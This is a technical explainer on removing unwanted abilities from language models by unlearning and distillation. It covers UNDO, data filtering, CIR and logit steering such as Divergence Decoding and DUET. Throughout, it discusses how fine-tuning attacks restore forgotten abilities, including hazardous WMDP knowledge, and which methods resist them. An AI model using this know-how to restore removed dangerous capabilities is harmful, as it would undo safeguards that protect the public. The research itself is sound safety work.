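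The table shows the language teachers' loss on 500,000 held-out tokens of each language. A higher loss means worse predictions.

| Teacher | English (retain) | Korean (forget) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before unlearning | 4.94 | 3.47 |
| MaxEnt, setting used for distillation | 4.99 | 12.38 |
| GradDiff, range over eight learning rates | 4.99 to 5.08 | 30.56 to 35.13 |
| RMU, range over eight learning rates | 5.46 to 9.85 | 7.27 to 11.28 |

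Before unlearning, the English loss was 4.94, which means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among e^4.94, or about 139, equally likely tokens. These models were therefore weak and had little English ability to lose. The Korean figure is only 32 tokens, perhaps because the tokenizer splits Korean into smaller pieces that are easier to predict.

MaxEnt's target on forget data is a uniform guess. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the loss of such a guess is

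−ln(1/256,000) = ln(256,000) ≈ 12.45

The MaxEnt teacher's 12.38 is very close to that, so its predictions on Korean text contain almost no information about the next token. Its English got only slightly worse, with the number of equally likely tokens rising from 139 to 147.

After GradDiff, the teacher's loss of 30.56 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ for the right token, some 70 million times lower than a uniform guess would give it. The probability fell this far because gradient ascent has no limit on how low it can push it. The teacher could get the same loss by recognizing that a text is Korean and ruling out all Korean tokens, so the result doesn't prove that it still knows which Korean word is right and avoids it.

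A clean model might well have a loss higher than 12.45, because Korean tokens hardly ever come next in English text.

GradDiff's extreme probabilities probably harm a student less than one might expect. Suppose the student already gives a Korean token a probability of 0.000001 and the teacher gives it 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. The formula above gives a gradient of only about 0.000001 on that token's logit, so training barely lowers the probability further. The student learns that the token is very unlikely, but not how unlikely. It still copies whatever the teacher predicts in place of Korean, which could be nonsense.

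### How fast the students relearned

In both settings, students of all three kinds of teacher relearned much more slowly than the unlearned teachers, which regained Korean or multiplication after a little fine-tuning. In some cases the students' relearning curves came close to those of the clean reference, which had never trained on the forget data. The ranking was the same whether Lee and colleagues averaged over the learning rates or took the most damaging one at each step.

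This fits the matching experiment. Unlearning kept the ability out of the teacher's outputs, though the teacher still had some knowledge of Korean grammar. That knowledge could not reach the fresh student, which learns only from the teacher's outputs and shares no weights with it.

The comparison is also fairly clean, since the teacher, student and reference have the same architecture and went through the same relearning test. However, the abilities are unusually easy to separate. Korean and English use different scripts and mostly different tokens, so a teacher can stop predicting one without affecting the other much. Multiplication and addition are harder to separate because they use the same digits and similar word problems, and the weakest result was in arithmetic.

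### A poor teacher limits the student

The exception was RMU in arithmetic. Its student relearned much faster than the students of the other methods, though it still resisted relearning better than the RMU teacher did. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the teacher, which had forgotten less arithmetic than the MaxEnt teacher and lost more of the abilities it was meant to keep. The table shows some of the settings they tried.

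| Teacher | Learning rate | Addition and subtraction (retain) | Multiplication and division (forget) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before unlearning | – | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| MaxEnt | 0.00007 | 83.0% | 5.3% |
| MaxEnt, used for distillation | 0.00009 | 79.5% | 1.3% |
| GradDiff | 0.000007 | 90.8% | 83.3% |
| GradDiff | 0.000008 | 81.5% | 1.5% |
| RMU | 0.000006 | 75.8% | 22.8% |
| RMU, used for distillation | 0.000008 | 61.5% | 6.8% |
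| RMU | 0.00001 | 44.3% | 2.5% |

No RMU setting comes close to MaxEnt. When RMU leaves 76% accuracy on addition and subtraction, the model still solves almost a quarter of the multiplication and division problems. Lowering that to 2.5% also removes about half of the retained ability. All the scores are multiples of 0.25 percentage points, which suggests a test of 400 problems, so the gap between 6.8% and 1.3% is about 22 problems, too many to attribute to chance.

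The damage to addition limits the student, because a student that copies a teacher with 62% accuracy will probably end up near 62% too. The leftover multiplication matters more than one would expect from the 6.8% figure, because logit distillation also passes on likely answers that the teacher doesn't give. Suppose that after unlearning, a teacher asked for 7 × 8 gives the wrong answer 54 a probability of 0.4 and the right answer 56 a probability of 0.3. The teacher gets the question wrong, but its student still learns to give 56 a high probability, and a short fine-tuning run can easily lift 56 above 54. A clean model would have spread its probability over many numbers and would need more fine-tuning to learn the right answer.

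A preliminary experiment by the same researchers produced a clearer failure. They used TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written children's stories, and made a small teacher unlearn how to tell stories involving trees. They then distilled it into a small student, which was vulnerable to relearning. They gave no figures, so it's hard to say how bad the failure was, but it shows that distillation doesn't make every kind of unlearning robust. Trees turn up in ordinary stories about birds, picnics and gardens. To forget them, a teacher would have to change its predictions in many places that aren't about trees, and the student could learn about trees from any place it missed.

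The GradDiff rows show how easily a developer could end up with a bad teacher. At a learning rate of 0.000007 the model forgot almost nothing, and at 0.000008 it forgot almost everything. At 0.00003, accuracy on the material it was meant to forget was back up to 28%. Each run took only ten steps, so trying many settings takes little compute. This has to be done before distillation, because the student will copy whatever the chosen teacher does.

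### Filtering the text but not the teacher

A student may still learn about the subject to be forgotten even if none of its training texts are about it, because it trains on the teacher's predictions, and these can carry information about the subject even when the text is harmless. Leaving out texts about the subject is therefore not a reliable substitute for unlearning.

Unlearn-and-Distill illustrates this with a company's data centres. The developer wants a model to forget that the company has a data centre in location Y, so a filter removes every sentence that mentions Y. One remaining sentence says that the company's data centre is in location Z, which is public knowledge. The next table gives invented probabilities for the word after "The company's data centre is in".

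| Where the target comes from | Y | Z | Other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The filtered text itself | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A contaminated teacher | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| A teacher that has unlearned Y | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

A model pretrained on the filtered text learns only about Z, but a student of the contaminated teacher can learn about Y from a sentence that doesn't mention it. The researchers therefore compare unlearning a teacher and distilling it to filtering the data and pretraining, rather than to filtering the data and distilling.

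They saw this problem in TinyStories as well. In a preliminary test, they removed the forget data from the distillation text but left the teacher unchanged, and the student still performed well on the forget data. Similar filtering worked much better with English and Korean. They attribute this to stories with and without the material to be forgotten having similar contexts, so the student could learn that material from the teacher's predictions on the harmless stories. A bilingual model, by contrast, assigns very little probability to Korean words in an English sentence.

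The benchmark experiments are consistent with this, since teachers passed on some of their benchmark training through text that contained no benchmark questions. Mansurov and colleagues point out that searching the student's training data for overlap with the benchmark would not reveal this kind of contamination. Their students were already pretrained, so a fresh student might inherit a different amount, but the argument about Y and Z does not depend on how the student is initialized.

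A better filter would have to examine the teacher's predictions as well as the text. Checking only the most likely token at each position isn't enough. If the teacher in the example slightly preferred Z, the top token would be harmless, but Y would still get nearly half the probability. Filtering is easier with sequence distillation, because the teacher has to write "Y" for the student to learn it, and a filter can search for the name. That search would still miss knowledge that affects the teacher's writing in less visible ways.

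### Is an unlearned teacher just a classifier?

In an online discussion of the work, one critic doubted that unlearning adds anything to filtering. The critic argued that an RMU model is roughly a model that produces noise if a text looks harmful and otherwise behaves as before, so distilling it would amount to running a classifier over the text and replacing the targets wherever the classifier flags something harmful.

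A developer could do that directly by labelling a few texts, training a classifier on them, and distilling the original teacher while skipping the flagged tokens or replacing them with noise. Using RMU instead would mainly save the compute needed to run a separate classifier, and the critic thought there were more efficient ways to save it, such as adding a small classifying component to the teacher.

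Some evidence supports this description of RMU. Ling and colleagues got gibberish from an RMU model after a mention of biosecurity, and the gibberish looks a lot like the output of a detector attached to a source of noise.

The researchers replied that unlearning needs far fewer labels. In the language experiment, MaxEnt ran for 100 steps with four texts per step, so it used about 400 Korean texts, and Lee and colleagues put the labelled share at less than 0.01% of the pretraining data. Filtering requires a decision about every document. But the critic had already proposed training a classifier on a small labelled sample and letting it decide about the rest, and it's hard to see why 400 texts would be enough to unlearn Korean but not to recognize it. Unlearning therefore has a real labelling advantage over human review of the whole corpus, but most of that advantage disappears when an automatic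 classifier does the filtering.

Their second reply was that a developer can unlearn, test the teacher, adjust the settings and try again before distillation. With filtering, the effect on the model becomes clear only after training. Iterating this way matters most when nobody knows in advance which texts produce a dangerous ability, since a model may acquire one by combining documents that look harmless individually. The developer can observe the ability in the trained teacher and remove it there without tracing it back to its sources.

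The critic answered that current unlearning is too shallow for such tests to mean much. A teacher may refuse to help with a weapon but still predict the relevant technical texts well, and the student learns from those predictions. Checking the classifier would be about as informative as running these tests. The TinyStories failure supports this worry, as do the many methods that pass output tests but fail relearning tests.

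However, a developer can test more than refusals. The Korean loss of 12.38 was measured on held-out forget text, so it directly measures how much a teacher's predictions would reveal on similar text during distillation. The quality of this test depends on the forget text available. Korean text is easy to collect, but knowledge that could help someone build a weapon may be scattered through thousands of ordinary chemistry and biology papers.

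The remaining disagreement is over whether an RMU teacher's predictions on harmless text differ from the original model's. If they are the same, the RMU teacher leaks location Y just as the original does, and the critic is right that it is only a filter. The critic was about 60% confident of this. The researchers expected small differences in the probabilities, and expected them to matter. Nobody in the discussion had run the experiment, which would be fairly simple. One student would learn from the RMU teacher and another from the original teacher with noise in place of the flagged predictions, and both would go through the same relearning test.

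The answer could also vary with the unlearning method. GradDiff and MaxEnt act directly on the output probabilities, so they may affect nearby harmless text quite differently than RMU does. In the arithmetic setting, RMU was both the worst teacher and the method that best fits the critic's description, but we can't tell from a single case whether the two are connected.

### The missing experiment with a planted forget set

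No published experiment seems to run all three steps with a fresh student. Several recent methods are similar, but their students start from the contaminated weights.

The closest work is *GUARD* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which removes facts about invented authors from models of 8 and 14 billion weights that write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning can reveal a fact even if the final answer is a refusal. *GUARD* first collects responses that reveal the facts and has another language model rewrite them so that the reasoning becomes uncertain and ends in a refusal. It then freezes the original model and trains a short sequence of artificial tokens that, when added to a prompt, makes the model respond in the rewritten style. The frozen model with these tokens is the teacher. The student is the same model without them, trained to match the teacher's probabilities for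 the 1,000 most likely tokens at each position.

Training covers both forget and retain questions, and the finished model no longer needs the extra tokens. But the teacher is the contaminated model with a prompt that changes its behavior, and the student starts as that same model, so neither ever had clean weights. The matching experiment gives good reason to suspect that the facts stay in the weights, even if they no longer appear in the reasoning or the answers.

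*Divergence Decoding* (2026) and Zhong, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *DUET*, likewise distil a steered teacher back into the model that needs cleaning.

Another approach removes the data exactly. *Efficient Verified Machine Unlearning For Distillation* (2025) splits the student into separate parts, each with its own set of teachers, and trains every part in stages, saving a copy at each stage. If someone asks for a document to be deleted from a teacher's training data, the developer retrains that teacher without it. The developer then restores the affected part of the student to the copy saved just before it first learned from that teacher, and repeats the later stages with the retrained teacher. No trace of the document remains in the student, because everything it learned from the old teacher has been discarded. The developer has to set this up before training begins, so the method can't be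 applied to an existing model that was trained without it.

There are also no larger replications. The biggest model Lee and colleagues tested, Gemma-2-2B, has about two billion weights, and they distilled it only into partly noised copies of itself. It is still unknown whether a fresh student of a much larger teacher would resist relearning equally well, and finding out would take roughly as much compute as pretraining the student.

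Adding the planting step should produce a better teacher, because planted facts are generally easier to unlearn than pretrained ones, and in the arithmetic experiment better teachers had more robust students. But a model with planted facts is a slightly artificial subject. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) notes that planting guarantees the model's exposure to the target knowledge but changes what the model knew before.

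The experimenter would also have to choose the distillation text carefully. TOFU's 4,000 question-answer pairs come to perhaps a few hundred thousand tokens, while the English and Korean student trained on two billion. General web text never mentions the invented authors, so a fresh student distilled on it would probably learn nothing about the retained authors or the forgotten ones, and its ignorance of the forgotten authors would not be evidence of unlearning. The experimenter would have to mix in many questions about both groups and take all the targets from the teacher. They would also need a student of the contaminated teacher, which Lee and colleagues left out. If that student learned about the forgotten authors and the student of the decontaminated teacher did not, unlearning would be the likely reason.

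## Cheaper distillation into a partly noised copy of the teacher

A student trained from scratch needs about as much training as its teacher got in pretraining. To reduce this, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), in which the student starts as a partly noised copy of the unlearned teacher. The copy keeps some of the teacher's useful structure, so it needs less training, but it may also keep some of the ability that unlearning was meant to remove. The forget data was again part of pretraining, so UNDO covers unlearning and distillation but not planting.

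### Damaging the copy

The developer first unlearns the teacher as before, then copies it and changes every weight in the copy:

new weight = (1 − α) × unlearned weight + α × β × noise

α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old weight to discard, and β scales the noise, which comes from Xavier initialization, a standard way to set a new network's random starting weights. With α = 0, the student is identical to the unlearned teacher and has nothing to relearn. With α = 1, the old weight is discarded entirely, and if β is also 1, the student is an ordinary fresh student.

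In a layer with 320 inputs and 1,280 outputs, a size that occurs in the language models, Xavier initialization draws numbers between about −0.061 and 0.061. Suppose a weight is 0.050 after unlearning and the draw is −0.030. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the new weight is

0.4 × 0.050 + 0.6 × 0.1 × (−0.030) = 0.0200 − 0.0018 = 0.0182

Nearly all of the change comes from shrinking the weight. Even the largest possible draw would add only 0.0037.

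Lee and colleagues varied both settings in the language models and found that α affected robustness and compute much more than β did. Standard-sized noise (β = 1) helped at α = 0.1, but at other values of α, a β of 0.05 to 0.5 typically worked as well or better. In a later test they left out the noise, and the method still worked. Shrinking the weights destroys no information by itself, since anyone who knew α could recover the unlearned teacher by dividing every weight by 1 − α. The old ability must therefore disappear during distillation, presumably because the student rebuilds its skills from small weights and overwrites much of what they encoded.

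Distillation uses the forward KL loss, with the undamaged unlearned model as the teacher. It stops when the student reaches 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set or after one epoch of the pretraining data, whichever comes first.

### Robustness and compute

Lee and colleagues place each student on a scale between the unlearned teacher and a clean model pretrained on filtered data:

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned only) / (P_data filtering − P_unlearned only)

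P is the model's performance on the forgotten ability after relearning. Suppose the unlearned teacher relearns to 80% accuracy on multiplication and division, the clean model to 50% and the UNDO student to 65%. The student's robustness is (65 − 80)/(50 − 80) = 0.5. A score of 0 means UNDO added no robustness beyond unlearning, and a score of 1 means the student resists relearning as well as a clean model. The measure of compute is the number of training steps UNDO takes, divided by the number needed to pretrain the clean model.

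The UNDO experiments used eleven values of α from 0.1 to 0.8, with β = 0.1, MaxEnt teachers and five random seeds. Higher values of α made students more robust but required more training. In the language setting, robustness rose roughly in proportion to compute, and even α = 0.2 made relearning noticeably slower. In arithmetic, robustness did not improve meaningfully until α reached about 0.55. At α = 0.6, students needed about 35% of the pretraining corpus in the language setting and 20% in arithmetic. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60% to 80% of the compute.

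The saving in compute is probably smaller than the saving in steps, because each distillation step also has to run the teacher, and running a model takes roughly a third as much compute as training it. If teacher and student are the same size, 60% to 80% of the steps would take about 80% to 107% of the compute. The stopping rule also allows some loss of ability. For example, the arithmetic student could stop training at 75.5% on addition and subtraction, 12 points below the contaminated model.

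UNDO did better than three other methods that might be expected to resist relearning. Sharpness-Aware Minimization (SAM) trains the model towards weights at which small changes barely affect the loss, which is meant to stop a little fine-tuning from reversing the unlearning. RepNoise pushes the model's activations on forget data towards random noise. UNDIAL uses distillation, as UNDO does, but doesn't damage the weights first. Lee and colleagues compared the models before relearning, after 40 steps of it and after 500. SAM and RepNoise did much worse after 500 steps, while UNDO had the best balance between retaining and forgetting abilities at all three points.

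UNDO also used far more training. Making the arithmetic MaxEnt teacher took ten steps, and repairing its damaged copy at α = 0.6 would take roughly 200. The comparison shows that the extra training improves robustness, but not whether another method could have gained more robustness from the same amount of training.

### The test on Gemma-2-2B

Lee and colleagues then tried UNDO on an existing model, Gemma-2-2B, using the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge. They made teachers with MaxEnt and RMU and distilled each into a copy with α = 0.25 and no noise. The students resisted relearning better than their teachers in both subjects and with both kinds of teacher.

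The students also scored an average of 4.88 points lower on MMLU, the general exam. Other methods reached a similar trade-off between general ability and resistance to relearning, so UNDO no longer had the clear advantage it had shown with the small models.

Lee and colleagues blame too little distillation. Gemma-2-2B was pretrained on two trillion tokens, and they distilled on 300 million, or 0.015% as many. They also lacked the original corpus and used a mixture of web pages, Wikipedia and machine-written instructions. With so little training, the students couldn't recover from heavier damage:

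| α | MMLU accuracy after distillation |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

At α = 0.6, the value used in the comparison on small models, the student performed no better than chance. If Gemma needed the same share of its corpus as the small models did, training would take 400 to 700 billion tokens, more than a thousand times as many as this run used. The explanation is plausible, but only a much larger run could confirm it.

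### Is a third of pretraining too much?

In the online discussion of the work, the critic who had compared unlearned teachers to classifiers was also disappointed that UNDO needed about 30% of pretraining compute to reach even half of the possible robustness, when one might have hoped for nearly full robustness at 1%. The critic thought that a developer willing to use half the compute of retraining might as well distil a fresh student, which would be more robust and less risky.

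The researchers replied that the percentages compare the noise levels and do not forecast results for large models. They said a company may have faster ways to distil, and that UNDO adds less to the cost if the company already plans to distil a model. They pointed out that developers previously had no option between ordinary unlearning and complete retraining.

The critic expected a full distillation to take around a tenth of the compute of pretraining, but in these experiments the two took about the same. This also surprised the researchers, who suggested that a different temperature might have sped up distillation, or that they had cut pretraining short, which would make distillation look slow by comparison. If the critic's estimate holds for larger models and UNDO's compute falls in proportion, getting half of the possible robustness would take about 3% of pretraining compute instead of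 30%. The critic also conceded that a company could use a light UNDO run as a trial before committing to a full distillation.

Both sides thought that the method might become cheaper if it damaged only the weights most involved in the unwanted ability.

### Lee's case against cheap removal

Lee later gave a more pessimistic view in a personal essay, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. Lee argues that training finds weights that are useful for prediction, and that the same weights support many abilities at once. To remove one ability, a developer has to reorganize that shared structure, and the work this takes depends on how much of it must change. Most unlearning methods leave that structure almost untouched.

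Lee concludes that robust removal requires doing enough damage to the model, though damage alone doesn't guarantee it. The search for a robust method that needs little compute may be misguided, because "the goal itself may be incoherent". Lee makes an exception for models that developers design for removal, for example by confining a subject to chosen weights during pretraining. For ordinary models, Lee supports the claim with the matching experiment and a general picture of how networks learn, but doesn't prove it.

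Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In 50 unlearning runs, forgetting survived fine-tuning if it happened before the loss on retain data had risen by 0.1%. Fine-tuning could usually reverse later forgetting. They found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, so it may not hold for other models.

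Their explanation is that unlearning one fact can also damage concepts it shares with other facts. A model can make "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is" by losing the link between France and Paris, or by losing the general concept of a capital. They found that an ordinary unlearning update for this fact also suppresses "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. Fine-tuning on other capitals would then restore the general concept, and the model would answer "Paris" again. Their method, CIR, finds the directions in the activations and gradients that many training texts share and removes them before computing each update, which leaves mostly what is specific to the fact.

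The two positions are partly compatible. Sondej and Yang warn against leaving damage in the finished model, because an attacker can repair it by fine-tuning and restore the forgotten facts in the process. With UNDO, the developer repairs the damage before release, using a teacher that no longer shows the forgotten ability. But Lee's claim that damage is necessary still conflicts with CIR's results, because CIR hardly disturbs the model and takes less than three GPU-seconds per fact.

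### Cheap methods put to the test

In their study of relearning, Xiao and colleagues combined CIR with their own technique, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which applies similar filtering to the loss. The table shows the percentage accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on WMDP in their experiments. The basic method, MLP Breaking, pushes the outputs of the layers thought to store most facts away from their original values.

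| Method | Cyber, unlearned | Cyber, relearned | MMLU | Biology, unlearned | Biology, relearned | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 57.6 | – | 65.1 | 64.0 | – | 65.1 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 61.8 | 29.9 | 58.8 | 58.7 |
| with CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 | 22.1 | 29.7 | 64.8 |
| with CIR and MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 | 22.8 | 26.4 | 64.5 |

With both techniques, accuracy on biology after relearning was close to the 25% expected from guessing, and MMLU fell by only 0.6 points. No student was distilled. Most of the improvement came from CIR, since MCU without it lowered relearned accuracy by only 1 to 4 points. SAM's effect was inconsistent here too.

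These results are strong evidence against the claim that no low-compute method can work, but they come from Deeb and Roger's test, which is easier than Lee and colleagues' in one respect. Its fine-tuning data never contains the facts being tested, so the results don't show how quickly the model would learn those facts from text that contains them. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned on the forgotten ability itself.

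Sondej and Yang's target is also narrower, since their forget sets cover 144 biology questions and 203 cybersecurity questions. A language or arithmetic skill probably involves far more of the network than a few hundred facts do, as one of the UNDO researchers suggested in the online discussion.

In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) tried to remove a broader skill, Qwen3-8B's ability to program in Perl, while preserving its Python and Bash skills. When they applied RMU to a single layer, all five runs reached the target without unacceptable damage to other skills, but every model regained at least half of its lost Perl performance after training on eight examples. Editing more layers usually damaged other skills or made the model write truncated answers. In one run on all 36 layers, the share of Perl problems solved fell from 45.5% to 11.4% within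 six training steps, leaving little chance to stop at the right moment. None of the methods they tested, on facts or on programming, was at once selective, durable and harmless to related skills. This supports Lee's view for broad skills, although the results above suggest that RMU is a weak representative of the low-compute methods.

Saving a model for release can also erase small updates. Developers often train in 32-bit precision but release weights in a 16-bit format, and rounding removes any change smaller than roughly 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight. In two of Proud and Fram's early Perl runs, the saved models showed 2.3 to 7.2 times less forgetting than the models in training. Developers who rely on small updates should therefore test the exact weights they plan to release. UNDO at α = 0.25 starts by changing every weight by a quarter, so rounding should matter much less.

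Damaging only selected weights has had some success. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) zero the weights whose inputs are much more active on forget data than on retain data. Fine-tuning can change a weight only in proportion to its input's activity, so training on ordinary text can hardly restore these weights. On TOFU, they used a score that is higher when a model can reproduce more of the planted answers. After relearning, the 1-billion-weight model averaged 0.085, close to the clean model's 0.072 and well below NPO's 0.248.

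However, the damage was severe. Utility before relearning was 0.384, compared with 0.596 for the clean model. Removing cybersecurity knowledge from a 14-billion-weight model lowered MMLU from 78.8% to 66.8%, a larger loss than UNDO's, and accuracy on cybersecurity was still 42.9%. Lee's view that robustness requires damage fits this method better than it fits CIR. A rival pruning method moved the weights even further on TOFU but resisted relearning less well, so it matters which weights change.

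Adding noise without distillation has had mixed results. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (Tran and Woo, 2026) describes a method that, much like UNDO, shrinks the weights slightly and adds noise at each unlearning step, while ordinary training on the retain set repairs the damage. The image classifiers relearned the forgotten data slowly and stayed close to a retrained model in accuracy, but image generators relearned slightly faster with the noise than without it. Other low-compute methods don't aim to resist relearning. Full fine-tuning can reverse the method in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), though a developer who still controls the model can apply the same update again afterwards.

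All these comparisons treat slow relearning as a sign of removal. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows that models that compute the same function can relearn at different speeds if their weights represent it differently, even when developers filtered the unwanted material out of pretraining. UNDO changes the scale of the weights, which could account for some of its measured robustness. Lee and colleagues make this less likely by taking the best result from ten learning rates, but they can't rule it out.

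A developer who plans to distil anyway could prepare the teacher with a method that takes little compute. CIR would be a natural candidate, because it barely reduces the teacher's general ability, and the RMU arithmetic experiment showed how much a damaged teacher can limit its student's performance.

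## Teachers steered at run time: Divergence Decoding and DUET

In the experiments so far, fine-tuning on the forget set either introduced the unwanted material or tested whether it would return. Fine-tuning can also help remove that material. A developer fine-tunes a copy of a model on the forget set, observes what changes, and shifts the original model in the opposite direction. If the developer shifts the model's outputs instead of its weights, they can correct a teacher while it runs and train a student on the corrected outputs. The developer can also correct the outputs by adding an instruction to the prompt.

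### Fine-tuning as a tool for removal

The simplest version works on the weights. A task vector is the change that fine-tuning makes to them:

task vector = weights after fine-tuning − weights before

To remove a behavior, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model to show more of it, then subtracts the resulting change in weights (the task vector), scaled by some factor, from the original weights. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 Large on toxic online comments until 57% of its outputs were toxic. Subtracting the task vector reduced the original model's share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8% and raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text only from 16.4 to 16.9. Gradient ascent reduced the share to zero but raised perplexity above ten billion.

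Later results are less encouraging. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that plain subtraction doesn't reduce toxicity effectively in Llama-2-7B, because the toxic task vector shares a component with the vectors for harmless tasks. *LEAF-OPD* (Pang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the news articles in MUSE, subtraction lowered a model's score for knowledge of the forget set only from 63.9 to 63.7. That model had already trained on the articles, so further fine-tuning may have changed its weights too little to give a useful task vector.

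Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, subtracted logits instead of weights. They trained Llama-2-7B further on the Harry Potter books to get a "reinforced" model, whose predictions lean even more towards the books. At each position in the text, they computed

generic logits = original logits − 5 × max(0, reinforced logits − original logits)

which lowers every token that the extra training had made more likely. They then fine-tuned the original model to predict the token with the highest generic logit.

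This wasn't enough by itself. When the original model already gives almost all its probability to "Ron" or "Hermione", extra training can hardly raise either, so there is little to subtract. Eldan and Russinovich therefore replaced about 1,500 terms from the books with generic expressions ("Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy") and computed the original model's logits on the altered text. With both techniques, a score for familiarity with the books fell from 0.290 to 0.007.

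*Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* describes a method that trains a small assistant model to predict the forget texts and to treat every token as equally likely on retain texts. At run time, the method subtracts a multiple of the assistant's logits from the large model's. This makes memorized answers less likely on forget texts but leaves probabilities unchanged on retain texts, where it lowers every logit by the same amount. On TOFU's 10% task, forget quality was 0.52 with no loss of utility. But the assistant doesn't estimate what a clean model would predict, so the method can subtract too much. In one example, the steered model replied that Isaac Newton had never existed.

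### Two small models steer a large one

*Divergence Decoding* adds a second small model to estimate what a clean model would predict. For TOFU, the large contaminated model is an 8-billion-weight Llama that has trained on all 200 authors. The procedure has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a one-billion-weight Llama on the retain and forget sets together. This is the contaminated helper.
2. Fine-tune another copy of the small model on the retain set only. This is the clean helper.
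3. At each token, run both helpers alongside the large model and adjust its logits:

adjusted logits = large model's logits + α × (clean helper's logits − contaminated helper's logits)

This multiplies the large model's probability for each token by (p_clean / p_contaminated)^α and rescales the results to add up to one. If the helpers assign the same probabilities, as they should for a retained author, the large model's prediction doesn't change.

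Suppose the question is where an invented author was born, and the planted answer is Lisbon. The probabilities below are imaginary.

| | Lisbon | Paris | Rome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large contaminated model | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Contaminated helper | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Clean helper | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Ratio, clean to contaminated | 0.43 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Adjusted, α = 1 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
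| Adjusted, α = 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Adjusted, α = 3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.66 |

With α = 1, the products are 0.386, 0.120 and 0.120, and dividing each by their sum gives the adjusted probabilities. Lisbon is still by far the most likely. With α = 1.5, the three cities are about equally likely, as they might be in a clean model, and with α = 3, Lisbon becomes unlikely.

In the real experiment, the best α was 1.5 with one-billion-weight helpers and 1.2 with three-billion-weight helpers. Small models probably memorize less than large ones, so the difference between the helpers is smaller than the forget set's effect on the large model, and an α above 1 compensates for this.

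The helpers' training data differ between benchmarks. On the MUSE news articles, the contaminated helper was trained only on the forget set. TOFU's retain set is nine times as large as its forget set, so if each helper were trained on only one set, some of the difference between them would come from the amount of training.

A second, rank-based version finds the k tokens on which the models diverge most and blocks them or sharply lowers their logits. The table shows results on TOFU's 10% task. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the other three scores.

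| Model | Combined | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contaminated | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Clean reference | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| Steered, α = 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Steered by rank, k = 20 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Distilled from the α = 1.5 system | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| NPO | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Reinforced-model method | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.94 |
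| Single-assistant method | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.42 |

With α = 1.5, the steered system nearly matches the clean reference on all three measures. The rank version has the highest combined score, but only because it forgets more than a clean model would, so the α = 1.5 system is the better teacher.

These results depend on choosing α well, which is harder without a clean model to tune against. With α = 1 and the same helpers, the combined score was 0.59, below NPO's. The helpers should also come from the same model family. With small OLMo, Gemma or Qwen models as helpers, the combined score was between 0.44 and 0.59.

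The method suits planted facts especially well, because the clean helper has never trained on them. By contrast, a small model pretrained on web text has already learned something about Harry Potter, so even the "clean" helper would assign higher probability to the right answers, and the adjustment would be too weak.

### From a steered system to one model

Running two one-billion-weight helpers beside an 8-billion-weight model adds about 25% to the compute. To avoid this, *Divergence Decoding* freezes the steered system and uses it as a teacher. The student starts as a copy of the contaminated large model and learns to match the teacher's probabilities on the forget set. By the paper's formula, the compute saved by dropping the helpers equals the compute used for ten epochs of this training after the model has processed about 130 times as many tokens as the forget set contains. For a forget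 set as small as TOFU's, that is a few million tokens.

The student keeps most of the benefit, with a combined score of 0.73 against the teacher's 0.78. Its utility falls only from 1.00 to 0.95, although the distillation uses no retain data. In a test that samples many answers to each question, the student reveals no more than the clean reference does.

This experiment includes planting, a correction and distillation, but arranges them differently from the three-step test. The student is the contaminated model itself, so distillation is how the developer cleans it, and the experiment doesn't measure what a cleaned teacher passes on to another model.

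The researchers argue that distillation changes more than the last layers, because the gradients of its loss are largest in the middle layers, where earlier work suggests that models store facts. But they measured these gradients before changing any weights, so the measurements don't establish whether training removes the facts.

### DUET: a prompt as the teacher

In DUET, Zhong and colleagues steer the teacher with nothing but an instruction. The teacher is the original model with a sentence in its prompt telling it to answer as if it had never known the Harry Potter books. The student is the same model without that sentence. Training works as follows:

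1. Give the same question to both models, with the instruction added only for the teacher.
2. At the first position of the answer, find the 1,000 tokens with the highest teacher logits.
3. Train the student to match the teacher's logits for those tokens, using a loss that limits the influence of outliers.

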